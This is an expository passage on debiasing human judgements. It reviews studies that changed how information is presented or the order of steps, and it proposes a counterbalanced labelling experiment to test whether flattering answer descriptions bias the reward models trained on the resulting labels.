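Counterbalancing is an example of what researchers call technological debiasing, which changes something outside the person's mind and does not have to involve a computer. *Debiasing Judgements Using a Distributed Cognition Approach* (Dharanikota, Howie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 80 articles that tested 100 such measures. Fifty-nine of the measures changed how information was presented, for example by adding graphs or making certain facts more prominent. Another 34 changed the procedure, such as the order of steps, and seven changed the make-up of a group.

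The original researchers reported that 80 of the 100 measures worked, six worked partly and 14 did not, including two that increased bias. This success rate is a poor guide to the size of the benefit, because a measure counted as effective if it produced a statistically significant difference. Studies that found no benefit may also have gone unpublished, and all but two of the 80 measures were tested in laboratories or other controlled settings.

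Only seven of the studies addressed framing, and one of those found a benefit only under certain conditions. Another was the list-making experiment by Almashat and colleagues. The review classifies list-making as a change to the task, but list-making still depends on the person's effort, unlike swapping the order of two answers.

Dharanikota and colleagues excluded measures that rely on instruction, training or incentives, so their review cannot show that changing the presentation works better than those measures. They do give a reason to expect it: instructions rely on people's own awareness, motivation and attention. A labeller working quickly for pay may be short of all three.

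Kunar's research on breast X-rays gives some support. Delaying the red boxes reduced missed cancers, while an instruction to ignore them only partly worked. These were separate experiments, so they do not show which measure helps more.

A labelling project could make the comparison directly by adding flattering descriptions to pairs whose better answer is already known and randomly assigning labellers to three groups. The first group would read a warning and always see the description on the worse answer. The second would see the same arrangement without a warning. The third would also get no warning, but would see the description equally often on the better and worse answers. The project could then train a reward model on each group's labels and test it on new pairs without descriptions. If counterbalancing works as the formula predicts, the third group's model should rank the most pairs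 correctly, even though its labellers were as susceptible to the description as those in the second group.
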